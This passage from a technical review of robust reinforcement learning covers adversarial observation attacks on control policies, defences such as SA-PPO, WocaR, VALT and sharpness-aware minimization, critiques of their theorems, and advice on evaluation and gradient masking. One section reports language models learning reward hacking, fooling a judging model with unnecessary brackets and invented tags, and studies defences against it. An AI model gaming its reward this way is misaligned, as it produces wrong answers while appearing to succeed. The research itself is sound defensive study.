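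These results don't contradict the heat maps of Pattanaik and colleagues, who changed masses and frictions but left the observations accurate. Zhang and colleagues perturbed the observations and left the physics unchanged. An agent that copes better with a heavy torso can still fall when its observations are wrong.

Neither the choice of algorithm nor the attack budget explains the difference. DDPG did badly in the new test too, and the attack budgets were similar. If a variable's range spans about six standard deviations, a change of 0.075 standard deviations is about 1.3% of the range, compared with about 0.9% per variable in the 2017 training on Hopper.

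The training procedures may have differed, though. Zhang and colleagues describe naive adversarial training as putting adversarial states into the replay buffer, while the 2017 pseudocode appears to store the true states. Even so, the results fit the view that any gain in 2017 came from exploration rather than resistance to false observations.

### Penalizing changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues' defence doesn't attack the agent while it collects experience. SA-PPO works like this:

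1. Run ordinary episodes with accurate observations.
2. For each state visited, search within the budget for the false observation that changes the policy's average action most.
3. Add the squared size of that change to the training loss, along with the usual PPO terms.
4. Widen the search from zero to the full budget over the first three quarters of training, then keep it there.

If m(s) is the average action in state s and Σ the covariance of the random noise that PPO adds to its actions, the penalty is

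$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s\ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)}\ \left(m(\hat{s}) - m(s)\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(m(\hat{s}) - m(s)\right)$$

Dividing by the noise makes a given shift count for more when the policy's actions vary little.

Plain gradient steps would get stuck in step 2 because the search starts at the true state, where the change in action and its gradient are both zero. One remedy is to add random noise to each of ten gradient steps, which gets the search moving but may miss the largest change. The other, convex relaxation, works through the network layer by layer to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on how far the action can move, and training then lowers this limit. On Hopper, the policy trained with convex relaxation scored 3,704 without an attack, more than the policy trained with the noisy search, but it scored less than that policy under the worst attack (1,224).

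A theorem motivates the penalty. It limits the return that an attacker can destroy to a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance:

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s) - V_{\text{attacked}}(s)\right] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max}\ \max_{s,\,\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\left(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\right)$$

With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, no return can exceed 100 times the largest reward, so the limit is informative only when the probabilities change by less than about 0.5%. Support for the penalty therefore has to come from the experiments.

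Those experiments show a clear gain. SA-PPO's worst return on Hopper was nearly twice that of ordinary PPO, and its return without an attack was no lower than ordinary PPO's. On Humanoid, it scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the most damaging attack, while ordinary PPO fell from 5,271 to 884. But the Hopper results also show that a weak test can be misleading. The critic attack didn't reduce SA-PPO's return at all, while Robust Sarsa reduced it by 60%.

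The penalty smooths the policy but does not steer the agent toward a safer plan, such as taking the wide bridge in fog. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* with an example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb.

### Defences that plan for the attack

In 2021, four researchers from the 2020 paper trained agents against the learned adversary. Their method, ATLA, alternates between training the adversary against a frozen agent and training the agent against a frozen adversary. It can teach an agent to take the safer route, but Nakanishi and colleagues note that it needs about twice as many simulator steps. Adding SA-PPO's penalty to ATLA gives ATLA-SA-PPO, the method from the RobustRLlib benchmark.

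Liang and colleagues avoid training an adversary. Their method, WocaR, uses convex relaxation to calculate which actions an attacker could trigger in each state. A second critic then learns the worst-case value from the target

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{worst}}(s', \hat{a})$$

where A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that the attacker could trigger in the next state. The policy learns to favour actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. WocaR also adds a smoothness penalty that counts most in states where the choice of action matters most.

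Liang and colleagues' target resembles the rule in the 2019 supplement to Pattanaik's paper, but their convergence proof is sounder because they hold the policy fixed while they evaluate it. A small change in Q therefore can't suddenly change which actions the attacker can trigger.

The WocaR paper reports that on Walker2d, WocaR earned 20% more return in the worst case than PA-ATLA, which trains the agent and a PA-AD attacker in turn, and used about half the samples. The PA-ATLA agent had learned to jump on one leg, which the paper suggests may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. The WocaR agent lowered its body instead.

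Nakanishi and colleagues extended this kind of planning to SAC in 2025. Their method, VALT, exploits the fact that the attacker's value is simply the negative of the agent's. The agent's own critic can therefore show which false observations would do most harm. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, the critic's target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}' \sim \nu}\left[Q\left(s', \pi(\tilde{s}')\right)\right]$$

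where ν is an imagined attacker who doesn't always choose the worst observation. In the version called VALT-EPS, the attacker shows the worst observation found by gradient search with a fixed probability and a random one otherwise. In VALT-SOFT, the probability of a false observation increases exponentially as its value to the agent falls. Nakanishi and colleagues argue that such a softened attacker makes training more stable than a contest between two learning networks.

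They also tested most of the earlier defences under eight attacks each, including learned adversaries trained with PPO and with SAC. The budget on Hopper was again 0.075:

| Method | Simulator steps (millions) | No attack | Worst of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 | 3,018 | 871 |
| SA-PPO (2020) | 5 | 3,617 | 1,528 |
| ATLA-PPO with penalty (2021) | 10 | 3,484 | 1,806 |
| WocaR-PPO (2022) | 2 | 3,689 | 1,575 |
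| SAC, no defence | 0.5 | 3,199 | 2,979 |
| VALT-EPS (2025) | 0.5 | 3,297 | **3,212** |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from SAC. Undefended SAC kept 93% of its return, and its worst result was far better than any defended PPO agent's. VALT-EPS added another 233 points.

Results on Hopper are a poor guide to the other tasks. On HalfCheetah, with a perturbation budget of 0.15, ordinary SAC's return fell from 10,985 to −51 under attack, and even random noise reduced it to 6,411. VALT-EPS still had a return of 4,647 under the worst attack, but its return without an attack was only 6,027, 45% lower than ordinary SAC's.

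On Ant, SA-PPO's worst return was 3,196, compared with 2,757 for the better VALT version, though SA-PPO trained for more than three times as many steps. WocaR had the highest worst return of the PPO methods on Walker2d (3,791), but on Ant its worst return was −637, lower than ordinary PPO's −404.

How robust the SA-PPO agent appears on Walker2d depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Its return was 4,323 without an attack and at least 4,097 under random noise, MAD, a gradient attack and Robust Sarsa. Two types of learned adversary reduced it to 4,101 and 3,967 when trained with PPO, but to 293 and 281 when trained with SAC.

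### Whether robustness has to cost performance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, dispute the pessimistic reading of the three-state example. They argue that a best robust policy fails to exist only in a few exceptional states, which make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. In all other states, they claim, the best robust policy is the same as the best ordinary one, so robustness needn't reduce performance.

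Their proof covers only attackers that show the agent a false observation ŝ with the same best action as the true state. The attacker in the three-state example breaks this rule by showing S1 as S2, where a different action is best. The two results are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about how often a real attacker can show the agent a state with a different best action.

Exceptional states can matter a great deal even if they are rare in the state space. In Cart-Pole, the best action switches from left to right near the balanced position, where a good agent spends nearly all its time. On the narrow bridge, a small error about the agent's position can also make it steer the wrong way.

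The theory also assumes a finite set of actions. In Hopper, the best torques probably differ slightly from state to state, so the rule would exclude almost every false observation.

Li and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on this restriction. Ordinary training reduces a network's average error, but an attacker looks for the largest error. If a Q-function is wrong by 0.01 in 99% of states and by 5 in the rest, its average error is about 0.06, but an attacker who can reach those remaining states can exploit the error of 5. Li and colleagues therefore train the network to reduce an approximation of its maximum error. They report that the PPO version, CAR-PPO, gets better returns than earlier defences on MuJoCo tasks, both with and without attacks.

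VALT's HalfCheetah results show a large loss of performance in practice. This doesn't disprove a theorem about the best possible policy, but a developer choosing among the available methods can't assume that a policy will become robust without losing performance.

### Changes that the budget leaves out

All these defences are designed for small, independent changes to each observed number. Ezgi Korkmaz has studied whether they also help against other changes, using Atari games rather than simulated robots. In 2021, she compared the smallest perturbations that could change an agent's action. Those for adversarially trained agents contained more low spatial frequencies, meaning broad changes across the image instead of fine speckle. This suggests that adversarial training had made the agents more sensitive to broad changes.

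In 2023, Korkmaz tested image changes that don't depend on the policy, such as shifts in brightness and contrast, blurring and slight rotations. Normally trained agents often withstood them better than adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues note that the vulnerable agents included some trained with Zhang's method.

That method had looked very strong on Atari. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 lowered an ordinary DQN agent's score from 21 to −21. The agent trained with the penalty and convex relaxation still scored 21. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no attack within that limit would change any of its actions in the test episodes.

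Korkmaz's findings are consistent with this proof, because brightening an image by 5% of the full scale moves each pixel by about 13/255, which is 13 times the budget. But a brighter screen is more likely than a precisely calculated change to every pixel, so a guarantee for the smaller budget is weak evidence that a policy will be robust in ordinary use.

Wang and Liu's kitchen experiments support the same conclusion. Training with RADIAL, another defence against observation attacks, hardly helped the cooking agents when the kitchen contained a few extra objects in random places.

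More recent attacks change what an image shows. In 2025, Xiaolin Sun and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce false game frames that look realistic and fit the frames before them. They argue that recent defences did well largely because attacks that limit how much the pixels can change can hardly alter what an image shows. Their attack broke the defences they tested, including the most sophisticated.

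A smoother network can't solve this problem, because if a realistic frame shows the ball on the left when it is really on the right, moving left is the sensible response. An agent might detect that the frames don't match the effects of its own actions, but if the false frames are consistent enough, no policy that relies on them can play well.

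## Training for tolerance to weight changes

The defences described so far disturb an agent's observations, its actions or the physics during training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) disturbs the policy weights instead. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for image classifiers. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combined SAM with PPO and report that the resulting robots cope better with changes in mass and friction, although both stay fixed during training.

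### One update in four steps

SAM looks for weights at which the return stays high even after the most harmful change of length ρ:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho}\ \eta(\pi_{\theta+\epsilon})$$

Finding the inner minimum exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it with a single gradient step:

1. Compute the gradient g of the return at the current weights θ.
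2. Move the weights a distance ρ against it, to θ − ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this test point.
4. Go back to the original weights and apply the second gradient to them.

Evolution strategies also favour broad peaks, but they try many random changes, whereas SAM tries one that it expects to be harmful.

Suppose a policy has a single weight θ, and its return, in thousands, is the larger of

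$$3 - 100\,\theta^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - 0.5\,(\theta - 1)^2$$

The first curve is a narrow peak of height 3 at θ = 0, and the second is a broad peak of height 2 at θ = 1. If the weight can be off by 0.2, the return can drop to 1.28 at the narrow peak but only to 1.98 at the broad one.

Suppose training starts at θ = 0.05, on the side of the narrow peak, with a learning rate of 0.004. The return is 2.75 and the gradient is −10, so ordinary training moves the weight up the peak to 0.01, and the return rises to 2.99. SAM with ρ = 0.2 first moves against the gradient to 0.25, on the broad hill. The gradient there is +0.75, so SAM moves the original weight away from the narrow peak to 0.053, and the return falls to 2.72.

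Further SAM updates wouldn't reach the top of the broad hill, though. Beyond θ ≈ 0.12 the return rises to the right, so the test point is now 0.2 to the left of the weight. As θ approaches 0.2, the test point approaches the top of the narrow peak, where the gradient is zero. The weight therefore gets stuck near 0.2 with a return of 1.68, which is lower than either peak. A real network has thousands of weights and gets a new random batch for each update, so it probably won't get stuck in quite this way, but testing one point is still a poor substitute for searching the whole neighbourhood.

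Lee and Yoon's version, SAM+PPO, computes both gradients from the same batch of episodes, so it needs no extra simulation. The second gradient therefore describes how the disturbed policy would act in states that the undisturbed policy visited, and doesn't include falls that only the disturbed policy would suffer. This could matter a lot, because Block and colleagues found that a loss computed on fixed states can change smoothly while the return jumps. Lee and Yoon's printed algorithm also omits a minus sign from the PPO loss and, read literally, would lower the return.

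### Results on the walking tasks

In a simple navigation task, PPO took the shortest route, close to two obstacles with a narrow gap between them, while SAM+PPO stayed farther from them. This is the same choice as between the two bridges, so SAM may change an agent's plan as well as smooth its network.

For the main experiment, Lee and Yoon trained policies for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using networks with three hidden layers of 64 tanh units. They compared SAM+PPO with ordinary PPO, with RARL, which trains the policy against a learned opponent, and with robust natural actor-critic (RNAC), which optimizes for the worst transition probabilities within an uncertainty set. They trained each method with five seeds and ran 100 episodes per test. They trained PPO and SAM+PPO only on the default physics.

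The table shows the average return before and after three changes: random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each action, a 20% heavier torso, and 12% less friction.

| Change | Task | PPO | RNAC | RARL | SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 5,484 → 2,014 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → **4,949** |
| | Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,445 → 1,321 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → **2,312** |
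| | Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 4,147 → 652 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → **2,033** |
| Mass | HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 5,485 → 4,844 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → **6,210** |
| | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,303 → 1,759 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → **3,508** |
| | Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 4,373 → 741 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → **5,284** |
| Friction | HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 5,446 → 5,422 | 6,560 → 6,516 | 6,562 → **6,539** |
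| | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,653 → 679 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → **2,728** |
| | Walker2d | 4,996 → 4,756 | 4,438 → 3,844 | 4,426 → 2,828 | 5,073 → **5,134** |

SAM+PPO had the highest return after every change. It usually had the highest return before the change too, so part of its lead comes from greater skill. But skill can't explain the results with a heavier torso in Walker2d, where PPO lost 84% of its return and SAM+PPO lost none.

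RARL did almost as well as SAM+PPO with the heavier torso. But in a separate Hopper test with 30% added mass, RARL's return fell from 3,030 to 1,304, while SAM+PPO's fell from 3,588 to 3,513. Raising the friction by 24% hurt SAM+PPO much more than the added mass did, reducing its return to 1,571, but the other three methods scored only 581 to 887. When Lee and Yoon varied mass and friction together, SAM+PPO's advantage was clearest on slippery ground, and it did slightly worse than the others at very high friction.

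They also tested noisy rewards. Rewards don't affect a finished policy, so they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 during training and then tested without it. In Walker2d, this lowered PPO's return from 4,780 to 2,204 and SAM+PPO's from 5,120 to 4,226. In HalfCheetah, PPO's return fell by 1,132 and SAM+PPO's by 540, and in Hopper both fell only slightly. PPO's drop in Walker2d is surprisingly large, because the noise averages zero and a good walker earns nearly 5 points per step. Differences between training runs might account for some of it, but the tables don't show the spread across seeds.

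In Cart-Pole, PPO and SAM+PPO both scored a perfect 500. With random noise on the network's action scores, PPO fell to 464 and SAM+PPO to 481. Lee and Yoon didn't change the cart's mass or the pole's length.

Some of the printed numbers need checking. RARL's return on the default HalfCheetah is 4,996 in the action-noise test, 5,620 in the reward-noise test and about 6,560 in the mass and friction tests, and the paper doesn't explain why these differ. Another table compares TRPO with and without SAM, but its mass and friction figures for plain TRPO are identical to those for PPO in all three tasks. This looks like a copying error, so those rows are not evidence that SAM helps TRPO.

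The experiment also lacks two useful comparison groups. Agents trained with random weight changes of the same length would show whether the harmful direction matters. Agents trained with domain randomization would show whether SAM is better than the simplest method for handling changed physics.

### Cost and the search radius

SAM needs two gradients per update instead of one. The time per training iteration rose by 20% in Walker2d, 23% in HalfCheetah and 77% in Hopper. (The table prints a factor of 1.83 for HalfCheetah, but the times beside it, 1.22 and 1.5 seconds, give 1.23.)

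Over a whole training run, the difference was smaller. To reach a return of 3,000 in Hopper, SAM+PPO took 590 seconds, compared with 547 for PPO, 781 for RNAC and 2,411 for RARL. SAM+PPO used 15% fewer simulator steps than PPO.

The radius ρ needs tuning for each task. In Hopper, the useful range was narrow. A value of 0.01 worked best, 0.001 and 0.005 hardly improved robustness, and 0.05 and 0.1 made training unstable. Lee and Yoon used 0.05 for Cart-Pole.

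### Whether flatness explains the gains

Lee and Yoon measured flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction of weight space. SAM reduced this eigenvalue from 15,193 to 276 in HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 in Walker2d, and from 131 to 81 in Hopper.

The gains in robustness don't track these reductions in curvature. In HalfCheetah, the curvature fell by a factor of 55, and the share of the return that the policy kept with a heavier torso rose from 80 to 95%. In Hopper, the curvature fell by only 38%, yet that share rose from 48 to 100%. Three tasks are too few to settle the matter, but we wouldn't expect this pattern if flatness were the main cause.

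Research on image classifiers raises the same doubt. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained several types of network with and without SAM and other common regularizers. The regularized networks often ended in sharper regions than those trained without regularizers, yet still performed better. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make it look sharper without changing its outputs, but two of the sharpness measures they used are insensitive to this. SAM may therefore help for reasons other than flatness, perhaps by leading training to a different solution.

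### A theorem with its bound on the wrong side

Lee and Yoon also present a proof that flatness makes a policy robust to changed actions. They call a policy E-flat if its return stays exactly the same after every weight change of length up to E. They call it Δ-action-robust if its return stays the same when each action changes by up to Δ. According to their proposition, an E-flat policy is Δ\*-action-robust with

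$$\Delta^* \le \lVert J \rVert\, E + O(E^2)$$

where the Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the policy's average action with respect to the weights.

The inequality gives an upper bound on Δ\*, so it doesn't guarantee robustness, which would require a lower bound. For example, a policy that tolerates no change in its actions has Δ\* = 0, which satisfies the inequality.

The proof shows where the problem comes from:

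1. A weight change ε shifts the average action in state s by about J(s)ε, which is at most ‖J‖E long.
2. The policy draws its actions from a Gaussian with a fixed spread, so shifting the average is the same as adding the shift to each action. The return therefore stays the same under any shift that a weight change within the flat region produces.
3. The return therefore stays the same under all shifts of up to that length.

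The third step doesn't follow from the second, because small weight changes may not produce every possible action change. Suppose a robot has two wheels, and its policy has one weight, w, and sets both wheels' speeds to w. At each step, the robot loses points equal to the square of the difference between the two speeds. Changing w never affects the return, so the flat region and the upper bound are both unlimited. But slowing one wheel by 1 makes the robot lose a point at every step.

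*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) extends the proposition to regions where the return may drop by a small amount L̂. It also assumes that J has full row rank, meaning that weight changes can shift the average action in every direction. This assumption excludes the two-wheeled robot. For a single state, it would also give the missing lower bound, because weight changes of length up to E could then produce every action shift up to about σE, where σ is the smallest singular value of J.

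However, their proof never uses the rank assumption and again derives only an upper bound on a radius they call D\*. This gap affects their next result, a limit on how steeply the reward can change with the action. The limit contains the term L̂/D\*, which can be arbitrarily large if D\* can be close to zero.

For a walking robot, a lower bound for one state wouldn't be enough either. A Hopper episode has up to 1,000 steps with three torques each, so an attacker can choose up to 3,000 numbers, and a single weight change would have to reproduce them all. Lee and Yoon's Hopper policy has about 9,300 weights, but many states in a gait are nearly identical, so a small weight change can hardly raise a torque in one state and lower it in the next.

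A much weaker guarantee does hold. The last layer usually adds a separate bias to each torque, and changing these biases shifts every action by the same amount. An E-flat policy with such a layer therefore tolerates any constant action offset of length up to E. If E is SAM's radius in Hopper, 0.01, the guarantee covers offsets of up to 1% of the maximum torque. The noise in the experiments had a standard deviation 20 times as large and changed at every step, so even this corrected theorem wouldn't explain the measured gains.

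There is no proof that flatter policies tolerate changed physics better. Lee and Yoon call the link "informal" and argue only that changed transitions lead to changed rewards, which a flatter policy should tolerate better. The link does hold for the scalar controller. Its gain and actuator strength matter only as a product, so tolerance to changes in one is also tolerance to changes in the other.

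But SAM's objective covers equal changes to the gain in both directions, and the best gain by that measure is still 1.2 for any ρ below 1. That gain is too high if the actuator may be much stronger than its default, and SAM's objective does not depend on the actuator's range.

### Use in training language models

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. The model's answer is the action, and a second model often supplies the reward by scoring the answer. Because these scores contain errors, training can teach the model to exploit those errors, which is called reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model.

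Ackermann and colleagues argue that such errors often form narrow peaks, as when a judge gives a wrong answer a high score because of odd formatting. Their remedy, gradient regularization, penalizes the squared length of the gradient. If g₁ is the gradient of the loss at the current weights and g₂ the gradient after a small step of size ε along g₁, their code uses

$$g = g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)$$

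where γ sets the strength of the penalty. When γ equals ε, this is just g₂, which is SAM's update except that SAM fixes the length of the step. In their mathematics experiments both were 0.001, so the method there was close to SAM.

In one of these experiments, a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers on the test set:

| Model size | Before training | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
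|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | **41.0** |
| 1.5 billion weights | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | **67.8** |

Without a safeguard, models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented tags, and the larger model ended up worse than before training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the KL penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune its strength for this task. They did tune it for general instructions. On that task, for a model with 3 billion weights, a GPT-4.1 Nano judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer in 59.2% of cases with gradient regularization and 52.8% with the KL penalty. The smaller models gained less than 2 points. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could make reward hacking worse if the errors in the reward form broad peaks.

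*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses SAM to preserve variety in a language model's solutions. When a program checks the answers and training rewards only correct ones, the model tends to settle on a few familiar solutions. It then succeeds more often on the first attempt but may solve fewer problems when given hundreds of attempts. *Flat-RLVR* applies a SAM update only once every several steps, and in a timing test such an update took 0.4% longer than an ordinary one.

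On competition mathematics, adding SAM raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.8 to 67.3% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, while first-attempt accuracy went from 15.6 to 15.2%. Each method had only three seeds, and the 95% intervals overlap. But the average share solved within 256 attempts rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points in all six combinations of two models and three training algorithms, which makes a small real gain more plausible.

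The trade-off was clearer on programming problems. Ordinary training raised first-attempt accuracy from 42.3% to 56.7% but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 91.5% to 85.6%. With SAM, first-attempt accuracy was 54.5%, and 89.6% of problems were solved within 256 attempts.

Kim and colleagues also state a proposition that SAM reduces the concentration on familiar solutions. It mainly assumes that SAM's correction outweighs the remaining error terms over the course of training. Given their formula for one update, this assumption is the conclusion rearranged, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

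## Checking a claim that a policy has been made robust

Most papers support a claim of robustness in the same way. They train one policy normally and another with the new method, then perturb both and compare the returns. Such a comparison can mislead in several ways, and each of these steps prevents one of them:

1. State what the perturbations change and how large they may be. Otherwise a gain against false observations can pass for a gain against changed physics.
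2. Give both policies the same number of training steps. Otherwise the new policy may be better only because it trained for longer.
3. Train a third policy with random perturbations of the same size. If it does equally well, the adversary was unnecessary.
4. Attack the finished policy again, using everything known about its defence. It may have learned to resist only the attack it trained on.
5. Test kinds of perturbation that played no part in training. Otherwise tolerance to one kind of change can pass for general robustness.
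6. Report the return without any perturbation. Otherwise greater skill can pass for robustness.
7. Report every training run. Otherwise one lucky run can stand for the whole method.

### Where the comparisons go wrong

Schott and colleagues warn that a perturbation budget can also be so large that no policy could succeed. Training a comparison policy at the setting where the tested policy fails helps to show whether this is the case.

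Giving each method equal training can be hard. In the RobustRLlib benchmark, Chen and colleagues trained PPO for 2 million steps but ATLA-SA-PPO for about 5 million, because they kept the latter's original published settings. ATLA-SA-PPO outperformed PPO under false observations, but it had about 2.5 times as much training.

Computing time per step also varies between algorithms. On Walker2d, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours on their hardware, while 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours. A paper should therefore report both steps and computing time, and include the steps used to train an adversary in the total.

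A random control that draws noise uniformly between −ε and ε moves each reading by only ε/2 on average, whereas a gradient sign attack moves every reading by the full ε. A fairer control also moves each reading by the full ε, but up or down at random.

Tests with unfamiliar perturbations can reveal large weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues delayed the actions of two robust policies in Hopper by one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), the policies lost about two thirds of their score. A policy that controlled a two-armed robot from camera images kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% when the images were blurred.

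The return under attack is easier to interpret alongside the return without perturbation, because a hopper that stands still may keep 100% of its return under attack without ever having learned to hop. The return can also leave out important damage. When Chen and colleagues had a robot arm open a drawer, a policy trained on randomized physics succeeded as often as one trained with a safety constraint, but it exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while the constrained policy stayed within the limit in 84%.

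### What a few training runs can establish

Two training runs with identical settings can produce very different policies, because each starts from different random weights and collects different experience. Reporting only the best run favours methods whose results vary a lot.

For example, policies from a hypothetical method A might have an average return of 2,000 with a standard deviation of 200, while those from method B average 1,600 with a standard deviation of 800. If the returns are normally distributed, the best of 15 runs is on average about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2,350 for A and 2,990 for B. A paper that reported only each method's best run would show B ahead by about 640 points, but a developer who trained one policy with each method would get the better one from A about 69% of the time.

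In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) show how the scoring procedure can affect a comparison between algorithms that learn Atari games from little play. The published scores of one such algorithm, CURL, came from a procedure that took a maximum over several results. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, in the same way, its scores were far higher than CURL's published ones.

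Averaging all runs removes this bias, but a few runs still leave a wide margin of error. Imagine that five runs return 3,300, 3,100, 3,000, 2,900 and 1,200. Their average is 2,700 and their standard deviation s is about 851. The usual 95% interval is

$$2{,}700 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{851}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 2{,}700 \pm 1{,}060$$

so the method's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,640 to 3,760. (The formula assumes roughly normal returns, which is doubtful here because of the one failed run.) With the same spread, 20 runs would narrow the margin to about ±400. Running more episodes with the same five policies would measure each of them more precisely, but it wouldn't show how often training fails.

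Agarwal and colleagues found that studies usually rely on 3 to 10 runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and concluded that comparing median scores reliably takes about 50 to 100 runs. That number applies to medians on these games, and a MuJoCo study may need more or fewer.

Because so many runs are rarely practical, they recommend reporting bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the existing runs, with repetition, and measures how much the result varies between samples. With only three runs, the intervals are too narrow.

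They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision. But the lowest quarter may contain the failures that a robustness test is meant to find. Their performance profiles, which show the share of runs above each score, keep those failures visible. In the invented example, 80% of the runs score above 2,500, and the other 20% is the failed run.

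Averaging over runs can hide failures in another way. Suppose one policy earns 3,000 with a light torso and 500 with a heavy one, and a second policy trained by the same method does the reverse. A heat map averaged over both policies shows 1,750 at each mass, even though each policy has a worst-case return of 500. The tester should find each policy's minimum first, then average those minimums.

A paper should also report the average and worst-case performance over the tested settings. The two measures can rank policies differently, as in the example of the three invented hoppers, because failure in a small region of the settings hardly lowers the average.

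### When a defence hides the gradient

A defence can defeat gradient attacks by making the gradient useless, without removing any failures. This is called gradient masking. For example, the one-dimensional robot from earlier sections has value Q(s, a) = −s² − (s + a)², true state s = 1, and a policy that sets a to −0.9 times the reading. A defence that rounds each reading to the nearest 0.1 before the policy uses it would mask the gradient.

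A tiny change in the reading no longer changes the action, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack leaves the reading where it is. An attacker who tries readings throughout the allowed range does much better:

| Budget | Value under gradient attack | Value when trying many readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.010 | −1.078 |
| 0.5 | −1.010 | −1.303 |
| 1.0 | −1.010 | −2.000 |

The values in the last column are the same as they would be without rounding, so the defence prevented none of the damage.

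The table contains both of the usual warning signs that a gradient attack has failed to find damaging perturbations. First, a search without gradients lowers the return more than the gradient attack does, even though the gradient attack uses more information about the network. Second, the return under the gradient attack doesn't fall as the budget grows. With a large enough budget, the attacker can show the policy anything, so any policy that needs its observations should eventually do badly. A return that rises with the budget is even clearer evidence of a failed search, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

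Most research on gradient masking concerns image classifiers. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), for example, describes vote-reading networks that were so confident that numerical rounding reduced the gradient to zero. One attack on these networks also behaved irregularly as its budget grew.

*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) lists three causes of gradient masking: gradients that vanish or explode, randomness in the defence, and "shattered" gradients, which are incorrect. It also uses a third warning sign, which Athalye and colleagues identified in 2018: an attack with one gradient step does more damage than one with many.

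Overconfidence can mask the gradient of a DDQN policy as well. Multiplying all its Q-values by 100 changes none of its decisions. But if the best Q-value is then 150 above the others, the softmax gives the other actions probabilities of about 10⁻⁶⁵, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss that Huang and colleagues used then has a gradient of zero. The engineered loss of Pattanaik and colleagues keeps a usable gradient if the attacker computes it directly from the Q-values:

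$$\nabla_{s'} J = \nabla_{s'} Q(s', a_{\text{best}}) - \nabla_{s'} Q(s', a_w)$$

A tester should therefore always include an attack that doesn't use the policy's gradients. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) tests its classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use the network's internals. Random search is enough for a policy with a few inputs. With more inputs, a tester can use a learned adversary such as SA-RL, which learns from returns alone.

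An attacker who knows the defence can also work around it. In the rounding example, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, which gives the correct direction, towards lower readings.

The warning signs show that an attack has failed, but not why. The attack may be weak, like the one based on state values that did less damage than random noise to a walker trained with PPO and no defense.

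A policy can show no warning signs and still be vulnerable. The SA-PPO walker withstood gradient attacks and adversaries trained with PPO, but not those trained with SAC.

### Standard test suites

Researchers used to build their own tests, which made results hard to compare. *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), provides a common set of tests for policies under changed physics. It covers six MuJoCo tasks, varies one to three masses or frictions in each, and tests policies on an evenly spaced grid of those values. It can also apply forces to the robot's body, as in RARL.

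Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five of the tasks while varying three constants. They built every method on TD3 and trained each for 5 million steps, using ten seeds. The shared algorithm makes this comparison fairer than that of Tanabe and colleagues, who compared a DDPG version of RARL with methods that used TD3.

Their scores set ordinary TD3 to 0 and M2TD3, which searches for bad physics through its critic, to 1. These are the averages over the five tasks:

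| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, default physics only | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | **1.68** |
| M2TD3 | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
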